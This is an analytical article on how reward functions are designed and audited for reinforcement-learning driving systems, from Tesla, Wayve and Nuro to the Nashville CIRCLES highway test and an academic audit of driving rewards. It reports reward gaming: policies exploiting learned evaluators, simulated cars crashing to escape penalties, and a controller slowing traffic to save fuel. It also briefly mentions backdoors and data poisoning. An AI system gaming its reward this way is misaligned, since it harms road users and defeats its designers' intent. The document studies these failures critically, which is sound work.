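Elluswamy (2026) gave the plainest account of a Tesla reward while answering audience questions in an earlier talk with the same title, posted in February. The talk described a simulator that is itself a neural network. It takes recent video and the car's steering and pedal commands, and generates what the eight cameras would see next. The driving policy reacts to the generated video, the simulator generates the result, and the cycle repeats. A listener asked whether Tesla gives rewards or penalties for collisions in this simulator, and Elluswamy said that it does. Asked whether the model itself produces the penalties, he said that Tesla can use a model or explicit collision checks.

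The two methods would fail in different ways. An explicit check compares the positions of objects to detect contact, so it does not penalise a near miss unless the designer adds a safety margin. A model could learn to score near misses as well, but the policy may exploit its errors, as with the learned evaluators discussed in connection with Waymo. Elluswamy did not say how Tesla divides the work between the two methods, or what else it scores.

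A generated world can also get the scene wrong. Elluswamy showed a replay of an incident in which a Tesla drove too close to a pedestrian, and mentioned that the simulator had left out a stop sign. He considered this unimportant because the replay was testing how much room the newer software gave the pedestrian. In training, however, if the reward penalised running stop signs, a policy that drove through the junction would escape the penalty, and one that correctly stopped might lose points for the delay.

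Tesla adopted a single network partly to avoid writing down such trade-offs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports Elluswamy saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". His example is a large puddle that the car can avoid only by moving into the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far the car can see, so rules against driving through puddles and entering the oncoming lane would not determine which choice is better.

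This is a good argument against separate hand-written rules, but reinforcement learning brings part of the difficulty back. A reward that penalises only collisions gives the car no reason to avoid the puddle. If it also penalises driving through deep water, someone has to decide how large that penalty should be compared with the risk of meeting another car. Tesla can leave such choices to imitation, as Lu and colleagues did with ordinary driving, but then the policy depends on what human drivers happened to do.

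Tesla's accident figures don't measure whether the rewards work. In its October safety report, Tesla counted about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged and 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Nobody has independently audited these numbers. Tesla acknowledges that the fleet-wide comparisons in its submission to European regulators do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Even if the conditions matched, the comparison could not isolate the effect of a reward, because it is between FSD with a supervising driver and a person driving alone.

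### Asking drivers why they took over

Each time a driver takes over from FSD, Tesla gets a hint that the car did something wrong. In April 2026, Tesla began requiring drivers to explain why they took over. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 is now rolling out* (2026) reproduces a new line in the release notes asking drivers to help improve the system by selecting a reason on the main screen. Previously, drivers could send a voice message or ignore the request, which disappeared after a few seconds. Electrek reported that the new prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose an option or recorded a message.

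Tesla revised the prompt several times. The first version offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other", and after complaints Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation", according to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026). By June the options were "Navigation", "Parking", "Critical" and "Other". Some drivers had been dismissing the prompt by pressing the microphone button twice. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) reported that Tesla had stopped this by making every recording last at least three seconds. Version 15 removed the menu in November, and Teslarati could not establish why (*Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving*, 2026).

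None of these sources states that the answers feed a reward. Tesla says only that they help improve the system. Infobae, citing the website Not a Tesla App, reported that the answers directly influence which features Tesla develops first. Elluswamy describes how Tesla used a takeover itself as a test. After the driver intervened in the incident with the pedestrian, Tesla replayed the scene with newer software to check that the car now kept further away. Such a test can influence training only through what engineers do with the result.

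There is a plausible route from takeovers into reinforcement learning. In June Elluswamy said that the simulator can also be used to train policies, and the release notes mention hard examples from the fleet. Tesla might therefore select scenes in which drivers took over, let the policy practise them in simulation, and score it with a collision check. In that arrangement the takeover decides what the policy practises, and the reward comes from elsewhere. This is an inference, because Tesla has not said how it picks its hard examples. (Any route from customers' cars into training also gives an outsider something to poison.)

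The menu answers would have made a poor reward signal. Teslarati reports that many owners were annoyed enough to mark every takeover as "Critical". If 20 of 1,000 takeovers were dangerous and a tenth of drivers pressed "Critical" whatever happened, Tesla would receive 118 critical reports, of which only 20, about one in six, would concern danger. A reward that subtracted points for each report would mostly punish harmless behaviour. Much of that behaviour would probably be parking, which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the main reason for takeovers.

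The reason a driver gives for taking over can mislead Tesla even when the driver answers honestly. One of Teslarati's writers sometimes took over to reverse into a space, which FSD did not yet offer when parking to charge. The writer usually selected "Preference", which indicated to Tesla that the driver was unhappy with something the car had done. Drivers may also take over less often for reasons unrelated to how well the car drives. Since version 14.3.7, the car has shown owners how far they have travelled without intervening and recorded their longest streak, which gives those who want to keep a streak going a reason to let a doubtful manoeuvre pass.

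Tesla says version 15 improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but it doesn't define a critical intervention or give the baseline. Phil Duan, one of Tesla's self-driving leads, described this as "25x safer than v14". The two claims are equivalent only if drivers intervene in a constant share of dangerous situations, and Tesla has published no evidence that they do.

In version 15, a driver's correction directly changes what the car does in one case. If the driver twice cancels a slowdown at the same speed camera, the car saves the location as an exception and stops slowing there, which requires no reward or retraining.

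### Wayve's car and its safety driver

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, used takeovers to determine the reward in a 2018 experiment called "Learning to Drive in a Day". A car learned to drive on a real road with a safety driver ready to take over. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a post for Nuro, another self-driving company, describes the set-up. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed, and its reward was the average distance travelled before it broke a traffic rule. In practice, the safety driver judged when the car had gone wrong and took over, so the return from a run was the distance driven up to that moment.

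The learning method, DDPG, improves a policy with experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. In this field test, the car updated its policy while on the road, whereas companies normally release frozen policies.

Distance before a takeover is easy to measure, and a parked car scores zero, whereas under Lu and colleagues' reward it could score as well as one that drove perfectly. But the measure leaves out almost everything else that passengers care about. Comfort and reaching a destination don't count, so circling a quiet block scores as much per kilometre as taking someone home. A slow drift onto the verge and a swerve towards a cyclist are also treated the same, because each only ends the run.

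Whether it favours fast or slow driving depends on discounting. Suppose the safety driver takes over every ten minutes on average at 20 km/h, and every four minutes at 40 km/h. The slower car covers about 3.3 km between takeovers and the faster one about 2.7 km, so with no discounting the policy should drive slowly. If each second's distance counts for 10 percent less than that of the second before, the slow car's return falls to about 55 metres and the fast car's to about 107. The policy should then drive fast, because the extra takeovers are mostly too far in the future to count.

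The safety driver's temperament matters as much. A steady policy might keep to the middle of its lane but misread a bend and run off the road every 400 metres on average. A weaving policy might come within half a metre of the edge every 100 metres but run off only every 1,000 metres. The average distances before a takeover would be as follows.

| Safety driver | Steady policy | Weaving policy |
|---|---|---|
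| Cautious, takes over within half a metre of the edge | 400 m | 100 m |
| Lax, waits until the car is about to leave the road | 400 m | 1,000 m |

A cautious driver would train the car to hold its line and a lax one would train it to weave, because the reward depends entirely on how bad the driver thinks it is to come close to the edge. Neither driver is making a mistake. The cautious driver also ends runs that the car might have rescued, so it gets less practice at recovering than it would with a lax driver, who lets it take greater risks. If the same driver grows tired or comes to trust the car, the return rises even though the driving has not improved.

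In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls another experiment from 2018. Wayve trained a small network to predict a tiny image of the road ahead, and used it as a simulator to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The network's successor, GAIA, generates detailed scenes from several cameras.

Kendall's account of Wayve's current training is mostly about data. The company gathers recordings from dashcams, vehicle fleets and carmakers, looks for situations its system handles badly, and concentrates training on those. He mentions no reward and does not say that reinforcement learning trains the present model, so the 2018 experiments are poor evidence about the software Wayve now offers to carmakers such as Nissan. He divides driving quality into safety, "flow" (smooth and pleasant driving) and "utility" (navigation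 and reading the road's signs and markings). The 2018 reward would have reflected flow or utility only when a failure made the safety driver take over.

### Nuro, Nvidia and a test in Shanghai

Nuro's method, CIMRL, uses reinforcement learning only to select among trajectories proposed by models trained by imitation. Booher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reinforcement learning policies were not widely used in driving because rewards were hard to design and training needed scalable infrastructure. Selecting from sensible proposals makes the reward easier to design, since the car no longer has to learn smooth steering from it.

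CIMRL also estimates risk separately from reward. One learned function estimates the future reward each trajectory will bring, for things such as progress. Others estimate the risks of, for example, hitting another road user, hitting the edge of the road or exceeding the vehicle's physical limits. The system discards any trajectory for which any of these risks is above a set threshold, then selects from the rest. For example, if the policy gives five trajectories probabilities of 30, 20, 10, 25 and 15 percent and the last two are too risky, the remaining three are scaled up to 50, 33 and 17 percent. If every trajectory is too risky, a second policy trained to reduce risk selects one instead.

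With this design, progress cannot compensate for a risk above the threshold, as it could in a single weighted sum. But differences in risk below the threshold are ignored. If the limit is a 5 percent chance of a collision, a trajectory with a 4 percent chance and slightly better progress would rank above one with a 0.1 percent chance. The designers still have to choose the thresholds, and the risk estimates have to be accurate near them.

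In simulation, CIMRL collided less often than the imitation model that supplied its trajectories, though it left the road slightly more often. Booher and colleagues suspect that a quirk of that model caused the difference. Nuro also tested CIMRL on real roads and showed it creeping forward before crossing a junction where the cross traffic did not have to stop. The post contains no collision or takeover rate for these drives.

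Nvidia supplies tools that other companies can use for this kind of training. Nvidia's *How to post train autonomous vehicle models in closed loop* explains how developers can define their own rewards in AlpaGym, a training framework for its Alpamayo family of driving models, and improve a policy in closed-loop simulation. AlpaGym comes with default rewards and a method called GRPO, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same situation several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If several carmakers adopted the defaults unchanged, a single flaw in them could reach all of those makers' cars. Neither page identifies a production car trained this way.

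A research project has tested a similar approach on public roads. The Substack newsletter kashyap7x describes a policy that learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on generated near misses and cars cutting in. It drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai, through construction zones and rain, without a manual intervention. The result is encouraging, but the distance is short for measuring safety. A system that needed a takeover every 67 kilometres on average would still drive 200 kilometres without one about 5 percent of the time.

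The table lists the developers that say they have used reinforcement learning for driving, and the most advanced stage of deployment that they or people writing about them have described.

| Developer and system | Level of deployment | Stated reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Driver | Production | Rewards and penalties in simulation, with the Critic judging the driving; no formula | Waymo's posts |
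| Tesla, FSD (Supervised) and Robotaxi | Production | Penalties for simulated collisions; added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals; no formula | Elluswamy; Tesla North |
| Wayve, 2018 experiment | Field test | Distance driven before the safety driver took over | Booher and colleagues |
| Nuro, CIMRL | Field test | Preference or progress, with separate limits on several risks | Booher and colleagues |
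| Research policy tested in Shanghai | Field test | None given | kashyap7x |
| Nvidia, AlpaGym | Simulator only | Default rewards, or ones the developer defines | NVIDIA; Hugging Face |

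## The 100-car highway test of a learned speed controller

In November 2022 the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of American universities working with Nissan, Toyota and Tennessee's transport department, put 100 cars with a learned speed controller into morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained the controller and give the formula of its reward, along with four earlier versions and what went wrong with them. This is more than any company has disclosed about the reward for a car it sells or operates, but the reward isn't completely public because the paper gives the weights only as symbols.

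The consortium called the week-long test the MegaVanderTest. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes it as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

### How a few cars can calm a highway

The consortium wanted to reduce stop-and-go waves, or phantom jams, in which traffic slows or stops without an accident or lane closure. When one driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back through the traffic until some cars stop. Every car then burns extra fuel getting back up to speed.

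A car can weaken the wave by leaving more room and holding a steady speed. Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 20 metres per second and ten seconds at 10. A driver who copies these changes passes the wave on, but one who holds a constant 15 metres per second covers the same distance without braking, so the drivers behind don't have to brake either. The gap to the car ahead shrinks by 50 metres in each slow phase and grows by 50 metres in each fast one. If it is 70 metres at its widest, it never falls below 20.

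Jang and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which 21 people driving on a circular road soon produced stop-and-go waves. When one car switched to a hand-written controller, the variance in speed fell by 50 to 80 percent and fuel consumption by 20 to 40 percent. Smoothing traffic is harder on a highway, because other drivers can change lanes into the gap ahead of the controlled car.

### What the controller observed and controlled

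The controller in the Nashville test handled only speed, and a person steered. It worked through the Nissan Rogue's built-in adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. The policy chose the set speed and one of three following gaps, roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds.

Earlier versions had set the acceleration directly. That gave finer control, but the team could have fielded it on only a few vehicles. The cruise control version could run on nearly 100. To support as many car models as possible, the team also removed the distance to the car ahead from the policy's observations. The policy received the car's speed, its recent accelerations, its current cruise control settings, a recommended maximum gap, and a flag for whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres. The factory cruise control still measured the distance.

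The policy also received a target speed from a central server, the Speed Planner. The cars did not communicate with each other, so this was their only information about traffic further ahead. The planner relied on data from INRIX, a traffic data supplier. The data gave an average speed across all lanes for stretches of 500 to 800 metres and arrived about three minutes late. A car at 60 mph covers three miles in that time, and the part of the highway where cameras recorded the test is only 4.2 miles long. The planner therefore had to predict where a wave would be from delayed, averaged speeds.

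Two neural networks controlled the car's speed, one below 60 mph and one above. The low-speed network received more inputs, including the car's recent speeds and requested speeds, and the planner's targets for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre ahead.

The team also limited the policy's control of the car. In the versions that set acceleration, a failsafe braked the car if it came too close to the one ahead, and a gap-closing rule made it accelerate if it fell too far behind. With both cars at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the failsafe took over at a gap of 30 metres and the gap-closing rule at 180 metres. On the road, the final version relied on the factory cruise control to keep a safe distance. Such limits would matter even more if someone had tampered with the policy. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of tampering in simulation by planting a backdoor in a different learned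 controller, one designed to reduce congestion.

### Training on recorded traffic

Members of the consortium had previously worked with Flow, an open-source framework that connects reinforcement learning algorithms to detailed traffic simulators. Pan and colleagues used the same kind of simulator for the policies that blocked a slip road. Jang and colleagues report that in such simulations of part of a California highway, controlling 10 percent of the vehicles cut average fuel consumption across all vehicles by 25 percent.

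Detailed simulations run slowly and need careful calibration to reproduce the waves on a particular highway. For Nashville, the team built a simpler, single-lane simulation. The first car replays a trip that a driver recorded on Interstate 24. The car that is learning follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. Each simulated driver's acceleration depends on their speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The team chose settings that make small disturbances grow as they do in real traffic.

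The first car doesn't react to anything, but drivers seldom respond much to the car behind them. The limitation therefore matters less than it did in Lu and colleagues' simulator, where replayed cars ran into the back of the policy's car. Here the cars behind do react, and most of the fuel savings have to come from them. The team added a model of lane changes to test how well the controller worked when other cars cut in.

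Jang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the policy makes many simulated trips, choosing its actions partly at random. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the value network had estimated, and less likely if the return was lower. It also limits how much each round of updates can change these probabilities, so that a few lucky trips don't ruin a policy that already works. After training, the team exported the policy to a small computer in each car.

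The reward depended on a model of fuel consumption. An accurate model of a single vehicle has jumps where the gears change, and a policy could exploit them by varying its speed, which is the kind of driving the project was trying to eliminate. The consortium's energy specialists therefore smoothed out the jumps and averaged over similar vehicles, so that driving at a steady speed used the least fuel in the model.

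### Five versions of the reward

The true objective was to reduce the fuel that all the traffic burned per mile. Jang and colleagues could have rewarded this directly, once at the end of each run, but they expected such a sparse reward to be hard to learn from, so they penalised fuel use at every step instead. Over a fixed length of road, these penalties add up to the total fuel burned. However, a car burns the least fuel per second when it stands still, and Jang and colleagues call stopping the degenerate solution to the energy problem.

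The first version of the reward function penalised only the car's own fuel use and the square of its acceleration. The simulated cars opened very large gaps, and they also crashed, which Jang and colleagues describe as a way to avoid penalties. For example, if ordinary driving loses 0.3 points a step and a crash ends the run, a car that crashes after 50 steps loses 15 points, while one that drives safely for 1,000 steps loses 300.

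The second version added 1 point at every step and a penalty whenever the gap reached the limits at which the failsafe or the gap-closing rule took over. With the bonus, the safe trip in the example earns 700 points and the crash only 35. But the cars still crashed and left large gaps. Jang and colleagues don't explain why the bonus failed. It may have been too small, since continuing to drive increases the total reward only if the penalties average less than 1 point a step. Most of the policies also worsened fuel economy, and those that saved fuel for their own car saved none for the traffic as a whole.

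The third version penalized the fuel used by all 25 cars, the learning car and the 24 behind it. The team also let the policy observe the recent speeds of the car ahead and made it plan over a longer period. The crashing and stopping ended, and average fuel economy across the simulated traffic improved by 20 percent. Because the team changed several things at once, it is unclear which of them ended the crashes. The policy now kept the largest gap it could without triggering the gap-closing rule. This fit the formula, which did not penalize a gap until it reached the limit.

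Other drivers dislike large gaps and tend to fill them, though the gaps may save fuel. In the fourth version, the team added a small penalty that grew with the gap and gave the policy the planner's target speed. The gaps became reasonable and the improvement in fuel economy rose to 23 percent. The policy had therefore not needed such large gaps to save fuel, although knowing the target speed may also have helped.

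The fifth version is the one that ran on the road, where the policy adjusted the cruise control. Its reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃Ē − c₄G.

Here a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, and v_target the speed the planner suggested. Ē is the average rate at which the car and the simulated cars behind it burn fuel. G is 1 if the gap is at or beyond either limit, and 0 otherwise.

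| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus | 1 | Not stated; probably to make driving on worth more than ending the run |
| Squared acceleration | c₁ | Comfort, and less of the braking and speeding up that wastes fuel |
| Squared difference from the target speed | c₂ | Keeps the car close to the planner's suggestion |
| Average fuel consumption | c₃ | The main aim, covering the traffic behind as well as the car itself |
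| Gap outside the limits | c₄ | Discourages following too closely or falling too far back |

The reward function no longer has a separate penalty for large gaps. The penalty for deviating from the target speed probably still partly discourages them, because a car can open a large gap only by driving more slowly than the traffic ahead for a while.

Without numbers for c₁ to c₄, an outsider can't retrain the controller or work out its trade-offs. The penalty is 4c₂ for driving 2 metres per second below the target and 100c₂ for driving 10 below it, but whether a given fuel saving would justify either depends on c₃. Jang and colleagues are also inconsistent about the formula. Their diagram of the controller leaves out the constant bonus and penalises the size of the acceleration, not its square. The squared version penalises braking at 3 metres per second squared nine times as much as braking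 at 1, while the diagram's version penalises it three times as much.

### Savings in simulation

The team compared the low-speed network, the high-speed network and the two combined in simulations where 4 percent of the vehicles used the controller. Traffic moved at about 12 mph in the bottleneck and averaged about 40 mph in the shockwave. The ranges below cover two versions of the speed planner, which the team later combined.

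| Simulated traffic | Fuel economy without the controller | Fuel economy with it | Fuel saved | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, deployed combination | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg | 3% | 9% faster |
| Shockwave, deployed combination | 37.9 mpg | 46.0–49.2 mpg | 17–23% | 2% slower |
| Free flow, deployed combination | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg | None | Under 1% faster |
| Free flow, low-speed network alone | 36.9 mpg | 49.2–52.3 mpg | 25–29% | 28–34% slower |

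The team used two networks because of the result in the last row. Free-flowing traffic had no waves to smooth, and the low-speed network saved fuel by slowing traffic from 72 mph to about 50. This gave the best fuel economy in the table. The reward included a penalty for leaving the target speed, so either the penalty was too weak or the planner's targets were too low. The team switched to the high-speed network above 60 mph, which solved the problem on the road but did not correct its cause in training.

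In another simulation, using a recording of congested traffic on Interstate 24, the controller improved fuel economy by 9.1 percent. Jang and colleagues report an overall energy gain of 9 percent in simulation. On its website, the consortium says the technology could provide savings of 10 percent or more in real traffic.

### What the cameras recorded

Jang and colleagues do not report a percentage of fuel saved on the road. They could not know how the same traffic would have behaved without the test cars, and traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison.

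The team also had only one full day when everything worked. On Monday, five cars ran the learned controller and more than 80 others used ordinary cruise control. Bad weather kept most of the fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday, more than 80 cars ran the controller, but the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all because a query needed more and more computing power. The engineers fixed this by storing the results for reuse, and on Friday 100 cars ran with no recorded problems. The server faults were outside the policy, but the reward had trained the policy to stay near the planner's target, so bad data from the planner could affect the driving even if the policy worked as intended.

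The team measured the effect using recordings from 276 cameras along the highway, taken from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 in the morning. Speed varied less among vehicles close behind a test car than among those further back, and estimated fuel consumption was lower. For slower traffic, the team also estimated how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered, using the determinant of their variance matrix. On the Friday, the determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area over which the values spread is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 percent smaller for the closer group.

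This fits with the test cars smoothing the traffic, but the evidence for fuel savings is weaker than it looks. The comparison uses fuel burned per second, and vehicles close behind a test car also drove more slowly on average. A car that burns 10 percent less fuel per second while driving 10 percent slower uses the same amount per mile. The fuel use was also estimated by applying models to the video, not measured in the vehicles. And the test cars may have been most common at times or in lanes where traffic was already slower, in which case some of the difference would have existed without them.

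Jang and colleagues also compared Friday with Tuesday, which they treat as a day without automated cars. Speeds on Friday split less sharply into slow and fast clusters. But the weather was bad on Tuesday, and their log lists eight experimental cars running the controller that day. They call their findings preliminary and say further analysis might change them.

The simulations may also have had a larger share of controlled cars than the highway did. Test cars account for about 1 percent of the week's data points, while they made up 4 percent of the vehicles in the simulations. The highway share would have been higher at the busiest times, because the weekly figure includes the opposite direction and days when few cars ran the controller. Still, the difference is another reason not to expect the simulated savings on the road.

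Another reinforcement learning project has since used the cameras. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit Control System* (2025) describes a system that sets variable speed limits on Interstate 24. The paper uses the camera data to study how well the system warns drivers.

### Recording changes to a reward

Jang and colleagues' list of versions is unusual because it connects each change in the reward to the behaviour that prompted it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers keep such a record for every system of this kind and continue it after deployment. The six parts of a Reward Report cover the basic facts about the system, what it is meant to optimise, the people and institutions it affects, how it works, how its developers tested it, and how they will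 maintain it. The last part includes a changelog. Developers also list known cases of reward gaming, measures they monitor but do not reward, and ways for people to challenge the system's decisions.

One of their worked examples is a hypothetical deployment of a controller trained with Flow. Caltrans, California's transport department, runs the controller, which recommends accelerations to automated cars near a highway exit in Oakland. The reward combines terms for avoiding collisions, keeping a steady speed and keeping a steady following distance, and the parties agree on its parameters. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward about two minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. Caltrans monitors congestion and the number of vehicles getting through, but the reward includes neither.

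In the example, the system goes into use in January 2021, and Caltrans and the cities of Oakland and Berkeley agree to review it about every six weeks. In February they find that it performs worse than the simulations predicted. They retrain it to plan for 800 metres of road instead of 500, which appears to solve the problem.

In April Caltrans reports that the controller handles diesel vehicles badly and holds them back. The officials start to monitor diesel traffic separately but do not change the reward, because accidents and complaints from drivers have not increased. In May the new figures show significantly fewer diesel vehicles using the exit, but the officials still change nothing. By June diesel lorries are driving through residential streets in neighbouring Emeryville, where people complain about noise and fumes. At an emergency meeting, the officials use the changelog to trace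 the problem to the controller and set up a task force to recommend changes.

The example is invented, so it can't show that Reward Reports work, and it doesn't present them especially favourably. The officials had evidence of the fault on record ten weeks before the emergency meeting but did not act on it. By the last entry they still had not changed the reward. The two proposals were to pass a city ordinance keeping diesel vehicles off residential streets and to retrain the controller to behave properly around them. The record did spare the officials a long search for the cause when complaints came from residents outside the two cities that took part in the reviews.

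A Reward Report on the Nashville test could reuse most of what Jang and colleagues published. It would also need the missing weights and figures for effects that the reward did not measure directly, such as how often other drivers cut into the gaps and how much time drivers following the test cars lost.

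## An audit of published driving rewards

Anyone who has the numbers in a reward function can check it without training a policy, by calculating how it would score particular trips. Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, did this for reward functions from academic research on driving. They collected 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

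The audit used eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward score habits as well as outcomes, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged? |
| 2. Order of preference | Does it rank two trips the way people would? |
| 3. Risk tolerance | How often could a car crash and still score as well as one that stays parked? |
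| 4. Loopholes | Does the trained policy have a bad habit that earns reward? |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? |
| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms count the same outcome? |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the policy behaved well? |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the reward or the task? |

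### Rewarding habits as well as outcomes

The first check is for reward shaping. Knox and colleagues applied a rule from the standard textbooks that a reward should measure what the designer wants to happen and leave the program to work out how. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications broke this rule and two more arguably did. One of the remaining four was Wayve's 2018 experiment, which rewarded only distance driven. Knox and colleagues admit that the classification is subjective, because few driving papers state a true objective to compare the reward with.

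Some of the shaping terms look odd out of context. One reward penalised a car for having its turn signal on, and another gave a bonus for overtaking. A third, for the task of driving round a roundabout, subtracted half the square of the steering angle at every step. The steering penalty probably did little harm, since an angle of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) subtracted only 0.045 points, while driving at the ideal speed added 5.

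A shaping term can let a policy raise its total reward by driving worse. A penalty for a real outcome, such as fuel use, can also conflict with safety, because accelerating out of the way of a collision burns fuel. But if the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, avoiding the collision raises the total by far more than the extra fuel lowers it, and a policy that gets better at maximising the total also drives better.

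Knox and colleagues closely examined ten publications, including eight of the 13 that used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only one, about a racing game, discussed harm caused by shaping. It noted that the car did not take the best line round the track, partly because the reward kept the car in the middle. Most of the eight also did not report returns, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent crashes resulted from poor learning or from a flawed reward.

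### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People can often tell easily which of two drives is better, even though scoring a single drive is hard. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

They could calculate returns for nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Where a paper did not give the trip length or the car's speed, they estimated it, and they assumed that the car incurred no avoidable penalties before the crash. The rewards use different scales, so the returns below are comparable only within a row.

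| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, after imitation learning (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, with a preset target speed (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
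| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving among pedestrians (2019) | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crash among pedestrians, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure in the table follows from the published formula, and it is the one that fits the rest of the paper's calculation.)

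Seven of the nine rewards score a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked. In six of those seven, the trip with the crash earns at least 93 percent of what half a trip would earn, so the penalty for the collision itself is very small. The original reward for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues describe its units, it deducts 0.00002 points for completely wrecking the car and 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane. In the task with a separate motion planner, the reward deducts 50 points for a collision, and a car that should be doing 60 km/h loses the same amount by standing still for about five seconds.

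All nine rewards score the full trip above the crash. A collision usually ends the run, and the car then loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route, so policies trained on these rewards still have a reason to avoid crashes. The fault matters when the choice is between a dangerous trip and no trip, for example in thick fog. (Waymo's 2022 research reward ranks the parked car above the crash, but it gives nothing for progress.)

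Knox and colleagues did not discount later rewards, because they regard discounting as part of the learning method and not of the task. Discounting would be unlikely to help, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts only about 5 percent as much as an immediate one. When the car is about to set off, the discounted reward would therefore favour staying parked even less.

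### How many crashes a reward allows

The two rewards that passed the second check could still be too lenient, because real trips carry a risk of a crash, not a certainty. The third check finds the risk at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and assume that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. If G stands for the return, the two choices are equal when

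G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The trip with the crash adds another half, so the distance driven per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

On a 10 km trip with a reward of 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of C points for a crash, completing the trip earns 10 points, crashing halfway earns 5 − C, and staying parked earns 0. The formula gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10, so the distance per collision is ((C − 5)/10 + 0.5) × 10 = C kilometres. Each kilometre earns one point, so it takes C kilometres to offset a crash.

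With C at 100, a car that completes 9.5 trips (95 km) for every crash 5 km into a trip breaks even, so this reward scores driving above staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km. With C at 3, a car that crashes 5 km into a trip has already earned 5 points, so it finishes with 2 and outscores the parked car even if the crash was certain.

Penalties for delay lower the standard further. If the parked car loses 2 points for never arriving and C is still 100, the break-even distance falls from 100 km to 82.5 km.

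The indifference point is only a minimum standard. A policy trained with C at 100 can still earn more reward by crashing less often, and it may end up crashing much less than once every 100 km. But if it doesn't, the reward gives no reason to keep the car off the road.

For the pedestrian task, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision, or about 25 successful trips for every crash. For the junction, it was 0.11 km, or about five successful crossings. They compared these distances with an estimate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine rewards required driving that safe. Under the strictest one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still score as well as a parked car.

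The comparison is rough because the human figures include only police-reported crashes and the research tasks involved a lot of danger within a few metres of road. But neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000, and a car that crashes once in every 26 trips of 40 metres is unsafe. In the 10 km example, C would have to be about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and roughly 75,000 to match a sober one.

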